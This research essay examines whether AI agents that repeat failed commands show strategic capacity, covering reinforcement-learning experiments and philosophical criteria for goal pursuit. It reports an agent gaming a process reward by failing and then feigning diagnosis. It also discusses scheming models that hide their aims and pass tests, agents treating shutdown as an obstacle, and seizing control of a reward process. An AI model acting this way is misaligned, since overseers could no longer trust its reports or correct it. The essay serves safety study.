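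| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks solved | Changed tasks solved | Gap in points | Changed / original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, changed versions of different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, both versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

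Training with GRPO on ordinary tasks raised the model's success on both original and changed tasks. The gap between the two grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but success on changed tasks was 20 percent of success on original tasks both before and after training. The wider gap therefore doesn't show that the model became less adaptable. The model improved at terminal tasks in general, and its ability to cope with a change grew only in proportion.

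ECHO did better even though its training included no changed environments. A model that has learned to predict the terminal's output may more easily notice when the output is unexpected. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't test how the model used its predictions. But the result shows that a model trained on ordinary tasks can become more robust to change if it learns from more than the final outcome.

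Adding changed environments raised the share to 49 percent without hurting performance on the original tasks. This seems to be because the usual plan fails in a changed environment, so only attempts that depart from it earn a reward. After training on both versions of the tasks, the larger Qwen3-14B also improved, solving 35.5 percent of changed tasks, compared with 24.6 percent after training on the original ones alone. It did slightly better on the original tasks too.

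These gains are partly specific to how the tasks were made. The same generator produced the changed tasks for training and for the main test, so the model may have learned to expect the kinds of change the generator makes. On TB-Lite, a separate set of tasks, success rates were also higher after training that included changes, but they were very low overall. Qwen3-8B solved 2.7 percent of the changed tasks after ordinary training and 4.1 or 5.0 percent after training that included changes.

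An agent can also succeed more often on changed tasks without getting better at adaptive retrying. It can learn to inspect the system before it acts and so avoid failures, in which case its higher success rate doesn't show how it behaves after a failure.

### Rewarding the signs of a new diagnosis

If a reward for success teaches too little about adaptation, developers could reward the steps of adaptation. Singh and colleagues tried this, also with Qwen3-8B. They first required the model to label each command's purpose as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. After training with these labels and a reward only for success, the model solved 37.9 percent of the changed tasks, up from 29.5 percent without the labels.

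They then added small rewards for particular patterns of behaviour. One version, called Diagnosed Exploration, gave a reward of 0.1 for each of up to two new fixes the agent tried after a failure, if it had labelled a command as diagnosing or revising. It subtracted 0.05 if any command failed, and another 0.05 for each of up to three repeats of a command when nothing had changed in between.

The share of failures that the agent followed within two calls with a command labelled as diagnosing or revising rose from 31.5 to 88.2 percent. But the share of calls that failed also rose, from 17.0 to 41.2 percent, and success on changed tasks fell from 37.9 to 25.1 percent.

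One reason may be that the reward made it worthwhile to fail first and then appear to recover. An agent that solves a task without any failure receives a reward of 1, while an agent that solves it after one failure and two new fixes receives 1 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 1.15. The researchers gave only a quarter of the bonus when the task failed, so that extra failures could not raise the reward for failed runs, but they could still raise it for successful runs.

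Another version kept these rewards and added two more, for checking the result and for declaring the task complete, both of which required success. The agent trained with this version solved 38.8 percent of the changed tasks, about the same as with no extra rewards, although it still followed 84.7 percent of failures with a command labelled as diagnosis or revision. The model assigned these labels itself, and the reward did not depend on whether a diagnosis was right. An agent can learn to appear to adapt its retries much faster than it learns to find the cause of a failure.

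### A strong coding model before and after training

Singh and colleagues trained small models, and repetition may matter less in a stronger one. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 coding and terminal tasks that the company's experts built. The reward was the share of required checks that the agent's work passed, or zero if the agent broke any protected behaviour of the existing program. This partial credit lets the model learn from a task even when no attempt fully succeeds.

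After training, the model solved 43.4 percent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark in which models add new features to existing programs, compared with 31.0 percent before. The median run also fell from 150 to 98 steps on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. This drop could reflect less repetition, but an agent that gets more things right the first time also needs fewer steps.

The researchers then read pairs of runs, one from before training and one from after, on tasks that only the trained model had solved. The untrained model's failures fell into four recurring types, none of which is a loop. It left out a requirement, tested only the cases its own code already handled, broke something that used to work, or relied on an assumption it had not checked. Its median failed run on DeepSWE still passed 86 percent of the tests for the new feature, so the model had usually finished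 most of the work and made a mistake near the end.

On the same tasks, the trained model based its tests on the requirements instead of its own code, and built its own reference results when the task supplied none. These habits matter for adaptive retrying because an agent that tests only what it already expects to work never sees the failures that should make it reconsider a mistaken belief.

The pairs can't show how often training produced such habits, because they all came from tasks that the trained model solved and the untrained one didn't. Tasks that both versions failed, or that only the untrained version solved, were left out. The comparison is good evidence of how the trained model succeeded on the selected tasks, but it only weakly supports the claim that the model responds better to failure in general.

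Rewarding success on ordinary tasks seems to do little for adaptive retrying beyond making the agent more capable overall. The clearest improvement came from training on tasks in which the familiar plan no longer worked. The evidence for that improvement is a higher success rate after a change, which doesn't show how many retries followed from a new belief.

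## What repetition shows about strategic capacity

Strategic capacity is the ability to pursue a distant goal over many steps by choosing, changing and timing the means. Repetition alone doesn't show whether an agent has this capacity. An agent that runs the same failed command thirty times in a trajectory may seem determined, because it kept going after each failure, or incapable, because it didn't see that it was stuck.

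### Why writers on scheming care

The question matters to people who study scheming, in which an AI hides its aims to gain influence later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to get power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a model must understand that it is a model in training and know what the training rewards. It must care about what happens after the current "episode", the period over which training directly pushes it to get results. It must also believe that doing well in training will bring it or other AIs more power later.

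Carlsmith assumes throughout that the model is goal-directed, meaning it makes and carries out plans based on a picture of the world. He suspects that scheming requires more goal-directedness than most training tasks do. An assistant can earn much of its reward through learned rules of thumb, whereas a schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so serves its goals, and be ready to stop when it no longer does. His extreme example is AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft and adapts to many situations within it, but would need to be far more goal-directed to play well as a step in a long-term plan for power.

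*AI Deception* (2025) lists long-term planning, strategic reasoning and goal-directedness among the preconditions for deception, along with abilities such as persuasion and modelling other minds. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) gives a similar list: awareness of one's situation, choosing actions by their expected consequences, and representing what others believe. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that models may become better at scheming as they become better at useful tasks that need long-term planning.

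Strategic capacity is only one part of scheming. An agent that spends three days repairing a database and changes its plan when it finds that a backup is corrupt has some strategic capacity but hides nothing. Carlsmith likewise separates whether models will be goal-directed from whether goal-directed models will scheme.

### Repetition as a sign of determination

The case for treating repetition as goal pursuit has three premises:

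1. The agent continues after its action has failed.
2. Continuing after failure is persistence towards a goal.
3. Persistence towards a goal is part of strategic capacity.

Repetition is evidence of strategic capacity if three premises are true. The first is that the agent continued after failing, which the trajectory establishes. The second is that a strategist needs to keep pursuing a goal after setbacks, which is also true. The third, that continuing after failure is persistence towards a goal, is doubtful.

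Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, distinguish two technical meanings of "persistence". In research on random movement, a bacterium is persistent if it tends to keep moving in the same direction. In the philosophy of goal-directed behaviour, it is persistent if it returns to a course toward its goal after something has pushed it off. A bacterium that swims in a straight line away from its food is persistent only in the first sense. An agent that reruns a broken command thirty times is also persistent in the first sense, but this doesn't establish that it is pursuing a goal.

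A model can repeat a call by copying, without pursuing any goal. Gumaan's very small models were about as likely to repeat a call after a success message as after an error message. An agent repeating a call to reach a goal would have a reason to try again after an error, but usually not after a success. The repetition in these models therefore seems to have had little to do with whether they had got what the task required.

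Larger models may copy less, and some agents probably repeat a command because they are trying to finish the task. But a repeated command looks the same whether the agent is copying or trying to finish the task, so an observer needs other evidence to tell which it is.

Genuine persistence is only part of what a long task requires. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* treats persistence and adaptability as separate abilities that may underlie success on long tasks, and tests them with short, automatically generated exercises. Scores on a simple adaptability exercise based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench scores at r = 0.95. Three other exercises also had correlations above 0.8, so the adaptability result probably partly reflects general ability.

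### Repetition as a sign of incapacity

The opposite inference has two premises:

1. A strategic agent would notice that it was in a loop and leave it.
2. This agent stayed in a loop.

Looping in one setting does not show that a model lacks strategic capacity, because the same model can get stuck in one setting and recover in another. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, won most of the easy Wikipedia games in which it looped but few of the hard ones. Someone who saw only the hard games might wrongly conclude that the model could not abandon a failing route.

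The harness can also affect how often an agent loops. Qwen3-8B looped in about twice as many CodeGym runs when the harness compressed its history. The model was identical in both conditions, so the extra loops show that the model and harness together worked less well, not that the model had lost an ability. Similarly, people who can plan years ahead can still make perseverative errors on a card-sorting test.

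A model's output can also fail to reflect a goal that it represents internally. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a test of "obstacle persistence", in which the researchers start the model's next piece of code for it, sometimes with an unhelpful fragment such as "0 +". The model often completed the fragment with nonsense and then took up the right sub-goal on the next line. Even when the model never carried out the sub-goal, the researchers could often read it from internal components they call goal heads. In some of the failed cases, doubling the influence of these components put the model back on course.

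The test shows that a model can represent what it should do next and still fail to do it, which the incapacity argument doesn't account for. The test involved small steps in short programs, so it doesn't show that a looping agent has a distant goal.

Loops are still evidence of a limitation if they occur across many settings. If a model loops on easy tasks as well as hard ones, with the failed action and the error plainly in its input and plenty of steps left, the loops are hard to explain any other way. A single loop shows only that this model, in this harness, did not find a way past this obstacle.

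### A fixed end and varied means

Philosophers and psychologists have long used a better criterion than repetition, which is whether an agent reaches the same end by different means when something blocks its path. William James (1918) illustrates it in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, by comparing iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. The filings follow a fixed path, so whether they reach the magnet depends on accident. If a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never go around it. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet if nothing stands between them, but if someone builds a wall, he keeps the same end and climbs over the wall or finds another way round.

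James makes the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog at the bottom of a pail. If an upturned jar of water covers them, the bubbles collect at the top of the jar and stay there, while the frog explores until it finds its way down and out under the rim.

Varying a retry isn't enough to meet this criterion. If Romeo pressed himself against the wall at twenty different points, he would vary his movements without finding a way to Juliet. The agent that tried to launch its server with twenty versions of a blocked command would be doing much the same. To meet the criterion, an agent has to change the part of its approach that the obstacle affects.

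James used the criterion to decide which actions show a mind, but it can be useful even if we don't draw that conclusion. In one of his examples, an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and the frog wipes it off with its right foot. After the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog often uses its left one. The physiologist Pflüger and the writer Lewes saw this as a sign of purpose in the spinal cord, and James reports their reasoning without deciding whether it is sound. The example is a reason for caution about the criterion, because the frog reaches the same end by another means but few people would call it strategic.

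The philosopher Ernest Nagel divided goal-directed behaviour into two properties, persistence and plasticity, which Lee and McShea explain with a homing torpedo. The torpedo is persistent because it turns back towards its target ship after the noise of passing whales draws it off course. It is plastic because it can find the ship whether it starts from the south or the west. For a coding agent, persistence would mean returning to a repair after an unexpected error, and plasticity would mean completing the repair from different starting conditions, such as a missing library or a broken installer.

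These properties alone would count too many things as having goals. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push from any side, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Nagel excluded the ball because, unlike the torpedo's steering, it has no internal parts that adjust to one another to correct its course. A similar problem could arise with agents. A simple script that installs whatever library is named in an error message would return to its task after every error of that type, but the first obstacle of another type would stop it.

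Nagel's account also has trouble with goals that an agent cannot reach. He required the system to be able to adjust itself to reach the goal, but a person can search for the Holy Grail even though it does not exist. For the same reason, a test of strategic capacity should not count every failure against the agent, because an agent may try several sensible routes to a goal that nobody could reach.

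Lee and McShea propose ways to measure persistence and plasticity. Persistence is how much more likely than chance an entity is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity depends on how much longer the entity's path gets as it starts farther from the goal, compared with the path of an entity that heads straight there. Both are matters of degree, and an entity can have more of one than the other. Measuring either requires many movements or several trajectories, so a single loop is hardly enough.

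These measurements require a measure of the agent's distance from its goal. In the Wikipedia game, that could be the fewest links needed to reach the target page. An agent that keeps alternating between two pages makes no progress by this measure. Most coding tasks have no obvious equivalent, because a repair can look nearly finished and still rest on a wrong diagnosis.

### The digger wasp and its critics

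The digger wasp *Sphex* provides the best-known example of behaviour that looks purposeful but isn't. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, and comes out to drag it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version, she repeated this routine forty times without changing it. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous in cognitive science, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for such mechanical behaviour. Carlsmith uses a version of the word for systems whose apparent pursuit of a goal breaks down when conditions change a little.

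In *The Sphex story*, Fred Keijzer (2013) traced the story to its source and found that it leaves out some of the evidence. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879, reported forty repetitions by one wasp. But in another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. When the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test on another species, their wasp changed her routine after between four and seven repetitions.

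Jane Brockmann's 1985 experiment is the largest that Keijzer describes. She tested 31 wasps and moved each one's prey to up to 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the loop by dragging the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. When she tested 14 of them again, four stayed in the loop and five broke out. An observer who watched only one wasp could have reached very different conclusions about the species, depending on which wasp it was.

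The repetition may also serve a purpose. Brockmann thought putting the prey back in position was almost certainly an adaptation, because prey can get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner pointed out that some wasps use the visit to turn around inside the burrow. To drag the prey straight in, those wasps would have to make a new movement, not just skip a useless step.

A wasp can repeat one step and still be flexible in other parts of the same job, so the repetition can be a poor guide to the rest. Gerard Baerends could make wasps of a related species repeat their visit to the burrow up to twenty times. Yet these wasps looked after several nests at once, and after a single inspection of each nest they adjusted how many caterpillars they brought to it, even the next day.

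Keijzer criticises writers for generalising from one striking loop to the wasp's mind as a whole. He doesn't claim that wasps are good reasoners, and Brockmann's results include a good deal of rigid behaviour. People who share a screenshot of an agent typing the same command all night risk generalising about the agent in the same way.

### Soares on long tasks and "wanting"

If reaching a fixed end by varied means is the mark of goal pursuit, agents that succeed at long tasks may already show it. Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, makes an argument of this kind, which runs roughly as follows:

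1. A long task in the real world brings surprises that upset any plan.
2. An agent that drifts to a new target whenever this happens will not reliably reach the original one.
3. An agent that reliably succeeds must therefore keep returning to its target and find ways around whatever gets in the way.
4. An agent that does this "wants" the target in a behavioural sense.

Soares uses the example of a blender. Nobody would normally say a blender "wants" to blend apples, but people might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. He makes no claim about feelings or internal states.

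Soares regards the argument so far as almost true by definition, but he then adds two claims that are not. First, an agent may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it for or asked for, just as humans evolved desires that led to offspring and then invented birth control. Second, an agent that is good at removing obstacles may treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

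On Soares's account, repeatedly running the same blocked command is evidence against an agent wanting something, because the agent isn't finding a way around the obstacle. The argument therefore doesn't support the idea that repetition shows determination, although both describe an agent that keeps going.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, raised the main objection in the discussion below the post. He agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things but thought that Soares had overstated the link with long tasks. A language model asked to achieve X can suggest ways around obstacles to X, and it will do the same for Y if the request changes. Its user can therefore control what it "wants" through the prompt, whereas arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. Christiano objected that Soares had moved from the first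 meaning of "want" to the second.

One defender of Soares replied that a system still has wants even if people can see and choose them. In this view, whether those wants are visible and controllable is a separate question that the definition should not settle in advance. This seems right as a matter of definition, but the reply concedes much of what Christiano asked for. An agent's skill at getting around obstacles doesn't establish that it has a goal of its own.

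The exchange also covered whether a system could plan a long task without pursuing its outcome. Soares had argued elsewhere that no system can write a complete plan in advance, because the plan would need a branch for every surprise, so something has to keep reasoning as the results come in. Even a plan with ten steps and three possible results at each would need 59,049 branches.

A commenter answered that a person or program could ask the model for the best next action at every step. For example, developers could train a model for six-month projects by having people rate each hour of its work. Such a model might aim for actions that the raters will approve of rather than for the result six months later. The commenter conceded that this approach might perform worse, and that the argument would be less reassuring if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning rather than from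 imitating people or from a structure that people had designed. Developers use much more agentic reinforcement learning now than they did in 2023, so the argument has become less reassuring.

A later reviewer on the same site found the post's main point correct but obvious, and criticized the post for ignoring reasons for hope. An agent may want both to finish a task and to act with integrity, and integrity may win when the two conflict. Developers might build an agent that pursues a task but won't resist them to complete it. They could also avoid building agents that pursue long-term goals on their own, though the economic pressure to build them is strong. All three are compatible with high strategic capacity.

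### How much each observation should count

Bayes' theorem offers a way to compare repetition with rerouting as evidence. Let S be the hypothesis that an agent has strategic capacity for a certain type of work, and E something the agent does. Then

odds of S after seeing E = odds of S before × P(E | S) / P(E | not S).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the observation should hardly change anyone's belief in S. The probabilities in the following table are invented, and the last column assumes the observer initially gives S a 50 percent probability.

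| What the agent does | Probability if S is true | Probability if S is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief in S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats an action three times in a row | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 44% |
| Gets around one unannounced obstacle | 0.85 | 0.37 | 2.3 | 70% |
| Gets around three different unannounced obstacles | 0.61 | 0.05 | 12 | 92% |
| Gets around three obstacles after hints about the remedy | 0.61 | 0.34 | 1.8 | 64% |

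The probability of repetition is similar for agents with and without strategic capacity. This is because a strategic agent sometimes has good reason to repeat itself, while an agent without that capacity may give up on a hopeless command or reword it, producing no exact repeats.

If an agent repeats an action three times in one part of a run and gets around three obstacles in another, the ratios multiply to about 9.7 and belief in S ends at 91 percent, a figure the repetition barely changes. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two observations are independent once we know whether S is true.

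The obstacles need to be different for a similar reason. The figure of 0.61 comes from multiplying 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, which is valid only if each obstacle is an independent test. If all three are missing libraries, an agent that has learned to install missing libraries will get past every one. The second and third obstacles then add no evidence, and belief in S stays at 70 percent. Hints also weaken the evidence, because they make success more likely for an agent that can follow instructions but cannot diagnose a fault.

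The obstacles that Singh and colleagues build with AGNI suit this purpose well because the agent gets no warning and at least one model has already solved each changed task, so failure is informative too. With the invented numbers, failure at one such obstacle has a likelihood ratio of 0.15/0.63, or 0.24, which lowers belief in S from 50 to 19 percent, a much larger drop than three repeated actions produce.

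Some loops are stronger evidence than the first row of the table suggests. Suppose an agent makes the same useless swipe 38 times with the record in full view, and that this has a probability of 0.01 if S is true and 0.05 if it is false. The ratio is 0.2, and belief in S falls to 17 percent. This conclusion applies only to the type of work the agent was doing. An agent that can't operate a phone's time picker may still be able to manage a long software project.

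### Patience and hidden aims

An agent that gets around several obstacles in an hour has shown that it can choose and change its methods, but not that it can time their use over weeks or that it has an aim of its own. A chess program can find a way to win against many different defences, but its flexibility is limited to the game, so it does nothing if someone tips over the board.

Strategic patience means accepting a disadvantage now for a later benefit, and only when the benefit is worth it. Waiting alone does not show this kind of patience. The released K2-Horizon model learned to wait when a command produced no output, but this may be only a learned response to the lack of output.

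A test of this could have an agent run a simulated online service for twenty sessions, with a score for each session and instructions to maximise the total. In session 3, the agent can build a tool for moving the service's data, which would lower its score by 10 points. The agent can read in the service's documents that the old database will close in session 15, and can work out from other information there that the tool would then have an 80 percent chance of saving 30 points. The expected benefit is 24 points, so building the tool is worthwhile, but nobody tells the agent this.

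The same agent would also face two other versions of the test. In one, the database stays open and the tool is useless. In the other, the tool could save only 10 points, and building it would use more points than the 8 it is expected to save. A patient agent should build the tool only in the original version. An agent that builds it every time may just be preparing out of habit, and one that never builds it may be impatient or may have missed the information. The testers could distinguish these last two explanations by asking the agent afterwards when the database was due to close.

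Varying the closing date among sessions 5, 10 and 15 would show how far ahead the agent plans. The testers could also break the finished tool in session 8, or offer a quick gain that requires deleting it. An agent that repairs the tool and turns down the offer when the later benefit is larger has kept its long-term goal while changing how it pursues it. The agent should have reliable notes from earlier sessions throughout, or testers could mistake a lost record for impatience.

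Success on this test would be good evidence of patience but not of a hidden aim, since the testers gave the agent its goal openly. Evidence of a hidden aim would have to include actions that serve a goal nobody assigned, especially if they became more common when the agent believed nobody was watching. Carlsmith expects schemers to behave well on tests designed to expose them, so a negative result would be hard to interpret.

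He also warns that patient, deceptive behaviour need not come from a schemer. A model trained on month-long tasks that cares only about its reward within that month could still have a reason to help seize control of the reward process. It would plan ahead and might hide what it was doing, but its aims would end with the month. A test that could tell it from a schemer would have to offer a benefit that arrives only after the period that training rewards.
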